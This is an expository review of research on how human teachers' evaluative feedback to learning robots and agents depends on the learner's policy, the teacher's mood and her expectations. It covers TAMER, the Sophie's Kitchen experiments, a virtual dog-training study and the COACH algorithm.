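# How human evaluative feedback to learning robots varies with emotion, personality and expectations about the future

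## Evaluative feedback and the assumption that it depends only on behaviour

Evaluative feedback indicates how good a learner's behaviour was, but not what the learner should do instead. A parent gives it by saying "well done", and a person watching a robot work can give it by pressing one button for good and another for bad. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built robots and software agents that learn from such signals, largely because almost anyone can give them. A person doesn't need to know how to program to see that a robot has laid a table badly. The teacher is the person who gives the feedback, and the learner is the robot, software agent or person whose behaviour she evaluates.

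A robot arm carries a cup of water to a table and sets it down two centimetres from the edge. One teacher scores this +1 because the cup arrived full. Another scores it −1 because someone could easily knock the cup off. A week later, the first teacher may also give the same behaviour −1, perhaps because she has since seen the arm reach the middle of the table a dozen times and now expects that, or because she is tired or annoyed about something else.

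Many learning methods rely on the static feedback assumption, which is that, apart from random noise, feedback depends only on the situation the learner was in and what it did there.

### Reward, return and advantage

The terms state, action and policy come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error. The state is the learning method's description of the learner's situation when it acts. In the cup example, it might include the position of the gripper, whether it holds anything, and the distance to the table's edge. The learner cannot take into account anything the designer leaves out of this description, and designers usually leave out the teacher's mood. An action is something the learner can do in a state. The policy is the learner's current rule for choosing actions in each state, and it often involves some chance.

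A reward is a number that the learner receives after an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the rule for rewards in advance. Suppose the arm is holding the cup over the edge of the table. It can spill the water for a reward of 0, set the cup down at the edge for 4, or keep moving for 0 and set the cup down in the middle one step later for 10.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much each later reward counts:

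return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, carrying on has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is higher than the edge placement's return of 4. With γ = 0.3, carrying on has a return of 3, so the edge placement is better. With γ = 0, the learner considers only the next reward.

The value of a state is the return the learner can expect from there under its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what that policy would achieve on average in the same state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as the value of taking the action minus the value of the state. With γ still at 0.9, suppose a clumsy arm spills the water eight times in ten, uses the edge once and reaches the middle once. The value of its state is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.3, so the edge placement has an advantage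 of 4 − 1.3 = +2.7. After practice, the arm reaches the middle nine times in ten and uses the edge once, which raises the value to 8.5. The edge placement still earns 4, but its advantage is now 4 − 8.5 = −4.5 because the policy has changed.

### Evaluation among the ways of teaching a robot

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper that grew out of three workshops, sort teaching signals into four main types. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task herself or steers the robot's arm through it. In a correction, she adjusts the robot's movement, for example by pushing its arm inward when it heads for an edge or by telling it to go further. In a ranking, she puts several attempts in order. In an evaluation, she says only how good an attempt was, as a yes or no or as a number. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches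 in Social Robotics*, divide teaching signals more broadly into feedback on how good a past action was and guidance on what to do.

A demonstration requires the teacher to be able to do the task, a correction requires her to locate the error, and an evaluation requires only judgement. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the teacher to a sports coach who could never match the athlete. They also cite a 2018 study in which agents trained on human feedback outperformed their trainers at the task.

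A drawback of evaluative feedback is that a score contains little information and depends heavily on the person who gave it. Baraka and colleagues list the weaknesses of evaluation as subjectivity or bias, inconsistent signals, and a lack of specific guidance. They note that a robot may get conflicting feedback for similar actions from different people, or from one person whose attention varies. In their definition, the teacher judges against "predefined criteria", but it is unclear whether those criteria stay the same during teaching.

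How a robot learns from a score also depends on what kind of quantity it treats the score as. It can treat the score as a reward and add it up over time. It can treat it as a rough advantage, which indicates whether the action improved on the current policy. Or it can treat it as a label, the correct rating of an action in a given state, and learn to predict such labels.

### TAMER

The label reading gives the static feedback assumption its clearest form, in a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The learner gets no programmed reward at all. It supposes that the teacher has a function H(s, a) in her head that assigns a score to every action a in every state s, and it builds an estimate of that function, Ĥ, from the scores she gives. At each time step it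 runs through the same loop:

1. It checks whether the teacher has given a score since the last step. If she has not, it leaves Ĥ alone, since a silent teacher may have looked away or may have stopped because she is satisfied.
2. If there is a score, it works out which recent actions the score was probably about and compares the score with what Ĥ predicted for them. It then moves Ĥ part of the way towards the score.
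3. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ(s, a) for every action open to it, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the learner adjusts each weight by step size × error × feature. If the edge placement has a single feature equal to 1 and the step size is 0.1, a first score of +1 moves the learner's prediction from 0 to 0.1.

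It can be hard to tell which action a score refers to, because people react slowly and a robot may act several times a second. Knox and Stone handle this with a probability curve over the teacher's delay. The area under the curve for the period when an action was under way gives the probability that the score was meant for that action. In one of their tasks, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that a score arrives between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after its target, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a score arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The learner then averages the features of these actions, weighted by their credit, and updates Ĥ on the result.

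In the third step of the loop, the learner takes the action with the best predicted score right now and never adds up future scores, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by saying that the teacher has already looked ahead, so the robot doesn't have to. When she marks down the cup at the edge, she has already thought of the elbow. In a later paper, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011), they state outright that TAMER takes human feedback to be "fully informative about the quality of an action given the current state".

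Nine people used the method to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other methods in the comparison cleared five or close to none. Some of those other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Another nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Results on this task varied with the teacher. Agents trained by the best five people outperformed both versions of a standard reinforcement learner, and agents trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the stronger version. Selecting the best and worst teachers afterwards exaggerates the gap between them, and Knox and Stone did not measure what caused it. A computer science background does not seem to explain it, since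 the four people without one did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

TAMER is static because H has two inputs, the state and the action. Two different scores for the same placement can therefore only be noisy readings of one true number. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that the teacher judges every action against one fixed, ideal policy, regardless of the robot's own policy.

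Knox and Stone did not fully believe this assumption themselves. In their 2009 paper they call H "a moving target" and guess that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, so it must do more to earn the same score. They had not tested this idea, but they recommended learning algorithms that can follow a changing function. If a teacher's scores drift, TAMER's predictions will therefore drift with them. TAMER cannot distinguish a change in her standard from a change in the quality of the action.

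### What the assumption leaves out

The static feedback assumption fits on one line:

feedback = H(state, action) + noise

The alternative that the opening example suggests has more inputs:

feedback = f(state, action; policy, teacher's feelings, lasting traits, expectations) + noise

One teacher's scores can vary over time because the robot's policy changes as it learns and the teacher's feelings change during a session. Lasting traits, such as personality, make scores differ between teachers. Scores can also depend on what the teacher expects to happen next. A teacher who thinks the arm is about to nudge the cup inward can approve of the same placement that alarms a teacher who thinks the arm has finished. Some methods already account for one of these factors. COACH, for instance, treats each score as an advantage, which lets feedback depend on the policy.

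In principle, a designer could make feedback depend only on state and action by defining the state to include the teacher's mood, her personality and the robot's whole history. But the robot would then have to observe all of these, and mostly it can't.

These influences can't be treated as noise, because they don't average out. If a teacher's scores vary randomly around the right number with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent scores is typically off by about 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. But if she scores a full point lower whenever she is tired, the average of her tired scores is a point too low however many the robot collects, and more data only increases its confidence in the wrong number.

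A shift that affects every action equally does limited harm, since TAMER only needs to rank the actions correctly. It can still cause problems, because an action that the arm has never tried may still have a prediction of 0, so a teacher who praises everything can keep the arm on the first thing she praised. A shift does more harm when it coincides with particular actions. Suppose the teacher is lenient early on, when the arm mostly uses the edge, and gives +1. By the time the arm finds the middle, she has become strict and gives +0.5. The robot now ranks the edge above the middle, although she has never preferred it. If she goes on scoring, later −1s for the edge will correct the ranking. If she has stopped, the mistake stays. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris teachers had stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they believed they could not improve the agent any further.

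A proof about learning from demonstrations gives reason to worry about small systematic errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that when a robot infers a reward function from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in its assumed model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, however, the error in the reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to real human behaviour. These results apply to evaluative feedback only by analogy, because it consists of scores rather than demonstrations.

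In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores from 50 people who each watched software agents learn three video games for five or ten minutes per game. They used an image-recognition network to place similar snippets of behaviour near each other on a map, and coloured each snippet by its score. In two of the games, neighbouring snippets had very different colours. In the third, Bowling, the pattern was weaker. Ji and Chen conclude that teachers shift their criteria, rewarding exploration early and expecting results later. That may well be right, but the map cannot establish it because the colours show only the scores, not when people gave them. Noise in the scores would produce a similar picture, and so would any difference in behaviour that the teacher noticed and the network missed.

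*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) makes the broadest case against static models of the teacher. The title refers to a common model of human error, in which a person picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with how good it is. She often picks the worse option when the options are nearly equal and rarely when they are very unequal, regardless of who she is or how her day is going. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a usable model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Context matters because, for example, a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. The model should be dynamic because teachers learn about the robot as they go, and their energy and motivation change.

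Their paper is a call for research and reports no experiment. They acknowledge that researchers use simple models because these make learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make it harder. By their account, an earlier attempt to have algorithms learn people's biases from data had mixed results. The field has changed little since. Baraka and colleagues still describe current algorithms as often treating teachers as static and reliable, while Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists feedback among the things that change while a learner trains.

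Lindner and El-Assady had the least evidence about personal factors. They thought it likely that a conscientious person evaluates a robot differently in many tasks, but they had no data on this. They left open how personality affects the way people interact with AI systems, and whether any measurable trait affects feedback clearly enough for a robot to adapt to it.

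## Sophie's Kitchen: reward used for guidance and encouragement

TAMER treats every score as a comment on something the learner has already done. Three years before Knox and Stone published it, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab tested whether people use scores that way. In their study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 18 people played a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes the experiment more fully and reports several follow-ups.

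### The game

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. To bake the cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. One correct sequence takes 28 actions, and the kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters and end the attempt.

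Participants couldn't control Sophie or give it orders. They could only send it a score between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up for positive (green) or down for negative (red), and Sophie kept acting as they did. If they started the drag on an object, the score became an object reward. The researchers told participants that this would show Sophie what the score was about, but Sophie's learning method ignored the object. The researchers had added the option only to see how people would use it.

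Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s, and it favours the actions with the highest estimates. After each action it makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The step size α was 0.3 and the discount factor γ was 0.75. Unlike TAMER, this method treats the score as a reward and takes later rewards into account.

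The method fails if the teacher uses the reward to guide the next action. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, which was a wasted move. The teacher clicks on the bowl and gives +1, meaning "pick this up next". Sophie treats the +1 as a reward for putting the eggs back and becomes more likely to do it again.

The participants were volunteers from the campus community who rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. All but one taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

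### Rewards for actions that had not happened

Object rewards meant as feedback should have gone to the object Sophie had used last, but eight of the 18 participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards that way. In interviews after the game, many said they had used object rewards to indicate which object Sophie should or shouldn't use next. Others said they hadn't understood what object rewards meant to Sophie, so confusion may explain some of the mismatch. Slow reactions may also explain some of it, since a late reward for the flour could arrive when Sophie was already holding the spoon.

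A second measure gives stronger evidence of guidance, meaning attempts to steer Sophie's next action. Thomaz and her colleagues looked for positive scores on the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie hadn't yet done anything useful with the object, so there seemed to be nothing to praise. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such scores, and Thomaz and her colleagues conclude that these could only be guidance.

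That is convincing for the bowl but a little too strong for the tray. In the 28-action recipe, the empty tray stays on the shelf until the batter is ready, when Sophie has to turn back to fetch it. A teacher who clicked on the tray at that moment may have been praising the turn.

The experiment shows that most teachers sometimes used a reward to guide Sophie, although the instructions described rewards as feedback. It doesn't show how much of the feedback was guidance, because neither measure covers ordinary scores, which had no object attached. Rewards used as guidance don't fit the static feedback assumption, because they depend on what the teacher wants or expects Sophie to do next.

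### How teachers adapted to Sophie

The number of scores people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the game. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between people. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one score per action or more.

Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of Q-learning, in which the learner acts almost at random at first and the benefit of what it has learned appears only when it starts again after a failure. Thomaz and her colleagues attribute the increase in feedback to teachers' better understanding of the learner, though they call the interview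 evidence anecdotal. Sophie was also improving during this period, so teachers may have given more feedback because they saw more to praise.

Many people tried object rewards early in the session but had stopped by the last quarter, and said in interviews that these rewards "did not seem to be working". The object in fact made no difference to what Sophie learned. These teachers changed how they gave feedback because of what they had found out about the learner. A method that assumes a teacher uses the interface the same way throughout will misinterpret feedback from either the beginning or the end of the session.

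These teachers also gave more rewards later in training, although Q-learning benefits more from early ones.

### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz next gave teachers a way to guide Sophie without the reward. She removed object rewards and let teachers right-click on an object to draw a yellow square around it, which meant "Pay attention to this!" according to the instructions. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If a yellow square appeared during the pause, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise, it chose as usual. Scores still updated its estimates.

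Thomaz first tried this herself on a simplified version of the task, training ten Sophies with guidance and ten without. Guidance cut the number of actions needed from about 152 to 93. She then compared two groups of ordinary players on learning the task:

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
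| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

With guidance, Sophie also spent more of its time in states on or near a short route to the cake, 72% compared with 60% without it. Guidance helps here because it narrows the choice before Sophie acts, whereas a score can only correct the choice afterwards.

These results show that ordinary people can give useful guidance when they have a way to do it. They are weaker evidence about what people meant by their scores in the first experiment, because narrowing Sophie's choices to a sensible object would speed up learning even if nobody had used a reward as guidance.

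In another version of the game, Sophie looked back and forth between the objects it was choosing among before it acted. Compared with teachers who couldn't see it looking, teachers who could gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when it had many. Thomaz takes this as evidence that people teach better when the robot makes its uncertainty visible. A robot can therefore change the input it gets by what it reveals about its next action.

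A later extension of TAMER applies a similar idea to evaluation. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, the teacher has two buttons for good and bad behaviour and two more for good and bad intentions, so she can approve or reject an action the robot has only signalled without the robot applying her score to what it just did.

### What negative feedback asks for

A positive score fairly clearly means that the last action was good. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is about both the past and the teacher's intentions for future action. Thomaz's thesis explains that a negative score can mean that the last action was bad, but can also mean that the current state is bad and the next action should correct it.

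Ordinary Q-learning uses only the first meaning. After a negative score, it lowers its estimate for the last action and then chooses its next action as usual. Thomaz added an undo rule. If the last score was below −0.25 and the last action was reversible, Sophie reversed it. It put down what it had picked up, picked up what it had put down, or turned back. It couldn't undo using one object on another, such as adding eggs to the batter.

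An experiment tested the undo rule with 97 people who played online and were randomly assigned to different versions of the game. The online task was shorter, with no bowl or spoon. The rule reduced the average number of failures from 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie first baked the cake after 165 actions instead of 209. Total actions fell by 12%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

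The experiment measured how well Sophie learned, but teachers were not asked what they meant by their feedback. A robot that undoes actions a teacher dislikes will tend to avoid disasters, even if the teacher only wanted to comment on what it had done. The results therefore support undoing as a design more than a claim about teachers' intentions.

The same thesis gives a reason to think that teachers who give negative feedback don't always want a reversal. Leonardo, a physical robot in the same lab, learned through spoken dialogue to do tasks such as switching on a row of buttons. If Leonardo attempted a task and the teacher said "not quite", it stayed where it was and waited for her to lead it through the remaining steps. Sophie's rule treats negative feedback as a sign that the teacher wants the robot to go back, whereas Leonardo's treats it as a sign that she wants it to carry on and fix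 the problem. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a teacher might give the same −1 for a cup at the edge of a table whether she wants the robot arm to pick it up again or push it inward.

### Why teachers gave so much praise

On average, 69.8% of each participant's scores in the first experiment were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative scores even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation that Sophie improved and so earned more praise.

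They suggest that people treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and that they may have felt bad about giving negative scores. The interviews offer some support, since a number of participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. But a person can believe this about teaching without wanting to keep the robot's spirits up. The interviews also had no set questions, so the remarks don't show how many of the other participants would have agreed.

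Better evidence comes from a follow-up that let people direct a reward at Sophie itself. This was meant to separate feedback on an action ("that was good") from encouragement of the learner ("you're doing well"). MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article on these experiments, reports that the change evened out positive and negative rewards. This would be expected if people had been using the reward partly as encouragement and now had a separate way to give it. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

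Thomaz and her colleagues also offer a less social explanation. Q-learning doesn't visibly react to a negative score, so people may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring their criticism and stopped giving it. This was one reason the researchers built the undo rule. Politeness is another possibility, but it is hard to separate from encouragement because both lead people to hold back criticism. Participants had a reason to be honest, since part of their payment depended on Sophie's final performance.

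Teachers' use of reward for guidance may explain some of the praise. A teacher who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl can give the bowl one positive score, but steering her there with negative scores means rejecting the other objects one by one. The game also automatically sent a negative message after every disaster, so teachers had less need to add their own. It sent a positive message after every success too, but disasters are likely to be far more common early in training.

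It is also unclear whether 69.8% is too high. The figure counts positive scores but ignores their size. Seven scores of +0.3 and three of −0.7 are 70% positive, yet they add up to zero. A teacher could produce this pattern without trying to be encouraging or polite, by judging each action against Sophie's current policy. Such policy-dependent feedback would be mostly positive if most actions were slightly better than usual and a few were much worse. The teacher might also have low expectations of a beginner, and so praise Sophie for picking up the flour even if she then carries it to the oven.

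Strictly, positive bias is more praise than the behaviour alone would predict. To measure it, the researchers would have needed an independent rating of each of Sophie's actions to compare with the teachers' scores. A robot that hasn't yet baked a cake may still be doing many things right, so without such ratings it is impossible to tell from the early praise how generous the teachers were. Whatever its cause, a surplus of praise matters when a robot adds up its rewards, because the robot may collect more reward by repeating praised steps than by finishing the cake.

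## Dog training: opposite feedback for the same action

Sophie's behaviour depended on the scores it had received, so each teacher saw the robot behave differently. This makes it hard to tell whether they would have scored the same action differently. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by asking people to train a virtual dog whose behaviour was scripted. The scores had no effect on the dog, and at the end everyone scored the same step.

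### The experiment

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a dog on a grid and had to train it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walks straight across the green squares. An alright dog goes left, then up, then to the goal, which avoids the green squares but takes longer than necessary. A good dog takes the shortest route that avoids them.

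After every step, the participant set a slider that started in the middle. Its labels ranged from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for "Do Nothing".

Each person watched three walks from the same starting square. One group saw two bad walks first, another saw two alright ones and the third saw two good ones. Everyone's last walk was alright, and the researchers compared how the three groups scored its first step.

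| Group | First two walks | Last walk | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group's scores differed from those of both the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), which did not differ reliably from each other. The evidence that the improving group's scores were above zero is weaker (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The group's mean score is far below its median, so some people must have punished the dog for the step that most of the group rewarded.

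MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. Their means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest very roughly 15 to 20 people per group, which is small for scores that vary this much.

### Why a fixed score and fatigue both fail

The groups' scores for this step from this square differed by more than chance would explain, and the typical score changed sign between groups. Under the static feedback assumption, the step has one correct score, so the groups should have differed only by chance. The dog's earlier behaviour, or what the researchers had said about it, must have affected the scores.

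This conclusion depends on the groups containing similar people. The paper doesn't report how the researchers assigned people to the three conditions. If they did so at random, harsh teachers were unlikely to end up mostly in two of the groups. Each person saw only one history, so the claim that an individual teacher would score the step differently after a different history is also an inference from the difference between groups.

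Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they see less need to praise a learner that already behaves well, or perhaps because they are tired. Fatigue can explain why scores become rarer or move towards zero, but it can't easily explain why one group rewards a step that another punishes. Tired people may be harsher, but all three groups had scored only two short walks, so fatigue would have had to affect two groups and not the third.

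### How the advantage changes sign

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 2, the alright dog's detour is worth 5, and the shortest permitted route is worth 8. The detour's advantage is then 5 − 2 = +3 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that usually takes the shortest permitted route, although the detour is worth 5 in both cases.

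An earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues derives what happens as the learner gradually changes. If the dog takes the detour with probability p and otherwise crosses the green squares, its usual behaviour is worth 2(1 − p) + 5p = 2 + 3p. The advantage of the detour is then:

5 − (2 + 3p) = 3(1 − p)

The advantage of the detour is +3 when the dog never takes it, +1.5 when the dog takes it half the time, and 0 when the dog always does. If the dog then replaces the detour with the shortest route, its advantage drops below zero and ends at −3. A teacher who scores by advantage will therefore praise the detour at first, gradually stop, and eventually punish it.

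Animal trainers learn to do much the same. They praise a behaviour less as it becomes habitual, and they reward rough attempts at first but later reward only better ones.

The surplus of praise in Sophie's Kitchen is relevant here because advantages average to zero over the actions that the current policy takes in a state. Once the policy is the best possible, no advantage is positive. So a teacher is not giving pure advantages if her scores add up to a large positive total, or if she keeps praising a robot that already does everything right.

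### What the advantage does not explain

The advantage fits the scores from the improving and degrading groups but not those from the steady group. The steady group's dog repeated what it had done twice before, so its first step had an advantage of about zero, yet this group gave the lowest mean score of the three. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends in some way on the dog's policy, but weaker evidence that people's scores match the advantage.

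One possible explanation is that people judged the dog against both a fixed standard and its own past behavior. They had all seen the good dog's route, so they may have marked a dog down for not taking it, but been lenient if the dog had just stopped crossing the green squares.

Another possible explanation is that people were scoring what they expected the dog to do next. Whether a step to the left is good or bad depends on where the dog goes from there. The steady group had twice seen it lead to a detour. The degrading group had seen the dog do well and may have expected it to recover, while the improving group may have hoped it was about to do something clever. However, everyone had seen an example of the alright route and could have recognised how it began.

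People may also have been responding to whether the dog seemed to obey them. If the improving group punished the dog for crossing the green squares, the dog then seemed to have listened, while a steady dog that received low scores for its detour seemed to ignore them.

Disappointment could also explain a low score. Someone who has watched a dog do well twice may feel let down by a detour and score the detour low without working out what the dog's usual behaviour is worth. An experiment could test this by replacing the dog before the last walk. Disappointment with the first dog could carry over to the second, but a teacher who was estimating the second dog's advantage would have no reason to mark it down because of the first dog's record. The difference matters for training robots because an advantage applies to one action, whereas a disappointed teacher may mark down whatever the robot does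 next.

The experiment also covers only one step of one task, after two earlier walks, so it can't show whether a teacher who has watched a robot for an hour compares its latest attempt with the previous two or the previous hundred. Both the researchers' description of the dog and the dog's behaviour in the first two walks may have affected expectations. The choice of a dog may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues report that experience in training pets can affect how people give feedback.

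### How COACH learns

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the learning method in the same paper, assumes that each score estimates the advantage. Actor-critic methods combine an actor, the policy that chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. In COACH, the teacher takes the place of the critic.

The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, θ. Write π(s, a) for the probability that it chooses action a in state s, and ρ for the return it can expect. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ:

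∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ indicates how a quantity changes as θ changes, d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, counting later visits less, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the policy. In effect, the formula makes valuable actions more likely, especially in states the learner visits often.

Subtracting the value of the state from every Q(s, a) makes no difference to the result. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, and the subtracted parts cancel. What remains in place of Q(s, a) is the advantage. COACH replaces it with the teacher's score, f:

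change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner taking likely actions more often and so getting more scores for them.

Suppose the dog is equally likely to go left or straight on, and θ contains one preference number for each action. The dog goes left and gets +1. With a step size of 0.1, the preference for left rises by 0.05 and the preference for straight on falls by 0.05. This raises the probability of going left from 50% to about 52.5%.

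Where TAMER uses a probability curve to match scores to actions, COACH uses an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At each time step:

1. The learner chooses an action at random according to its policy's probabilities.
2. It fades the trace by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, and adds the action from d steps ago: e ← λe + ∇π/π. The delay d allows for the teacher's reaction time.
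3. It multiplies the trace by the teacher's score and updates the policy: θ ← θ + α × f × e. If she has given no score, f is 0 and the policy stays the same.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the teacher's scores equal the advantage on average. To give such scores, the teacher would have to know the learner's policy, but she can only estimate it from the actions she sees. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate her estimate is. The steady group's scores suggest another way real feedback can fail to meet the condition.

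### COACH against TAMER and Q-learning

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified version of TAMER, using a computer program as the teacher. The learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal while avoiding a row of bad squares. They ran each combination of method and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a bad square, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
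| Action quality: as above, but +1 for each other correct action | Performed poorly | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement: the exact advantage under the current policy | Mostly poor, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Q-learning did badly with action-quality feedback because, like an overpraised Sophie, it could go on collecting +1s by not finishing.

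COACH's result with improvement feedback is less impressive because the program gave it exactly the feedback it was designed for. The comparison may also have been unfair to TAMER. As written in the paper, the update rule for this version of TAMER adds a fraction of each score to the prediction instead of moving the prediction towards the score. If TAMER ran that way, old scores would never fade, which is a handicap when feedback changes over time.

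*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result on a 10-by-10 grid. Q-learning handled advantage feedback well there, although nobody has proved that it always will. TAMER again had difficulty.

Shah and colleagues also found that COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on the wrong policy when a teacher gives ordinary rewards. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 at once. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were 1. They propose a variant, E-COACH, that gives later feedback less weight. They prove that it converges, though not always to the best policy, whether the teacher gives rewards, advantages, or a 1 or 0 for whether the action was the one she wanted. This is useful because a designer rarely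 knows in advance which kind of feedback a teacher will give.

### Training a physical robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the teacher gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action from one second earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest one. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still counted for about 83% as much. The teacher could therefore use +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

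The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. For the fourth, it moved back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the fifth, the teacher first trained it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball leading it.

TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours and tended to forget what it had learned. The researchers constructed an example to show why. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after one reward for doing so, it moved forward.

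Because TAMER treats scores as ratings, modest praise can lower a high prediction. Suppose it predicts a score of 4 for staying still and 3.5 for moving forward. If the teacher gives +1 for staying still, and this moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards 1, it falls to 3.4 and the robot switches to moving forward. A teacher who praises less as the robot improves can cause this even if her opinion of the actions hasn't changed. With COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

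The only teacher was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. The demonstration is good evidence that COACH can use policy-dependent feedback, but not that most people would give it.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on visual features the researchers had designed by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to learn from the pixels of the video game Minecraft. Their version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network as the policy. Part of the network learns to compress images of the game before the teacher gives any scores, so her scores only have to train the rest.

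Deep COACH also keeps the probabilities of different actions fairly close together, so a few scores are enough to change which action is most likely. The researchers had seen ordinary COACH favor one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice.

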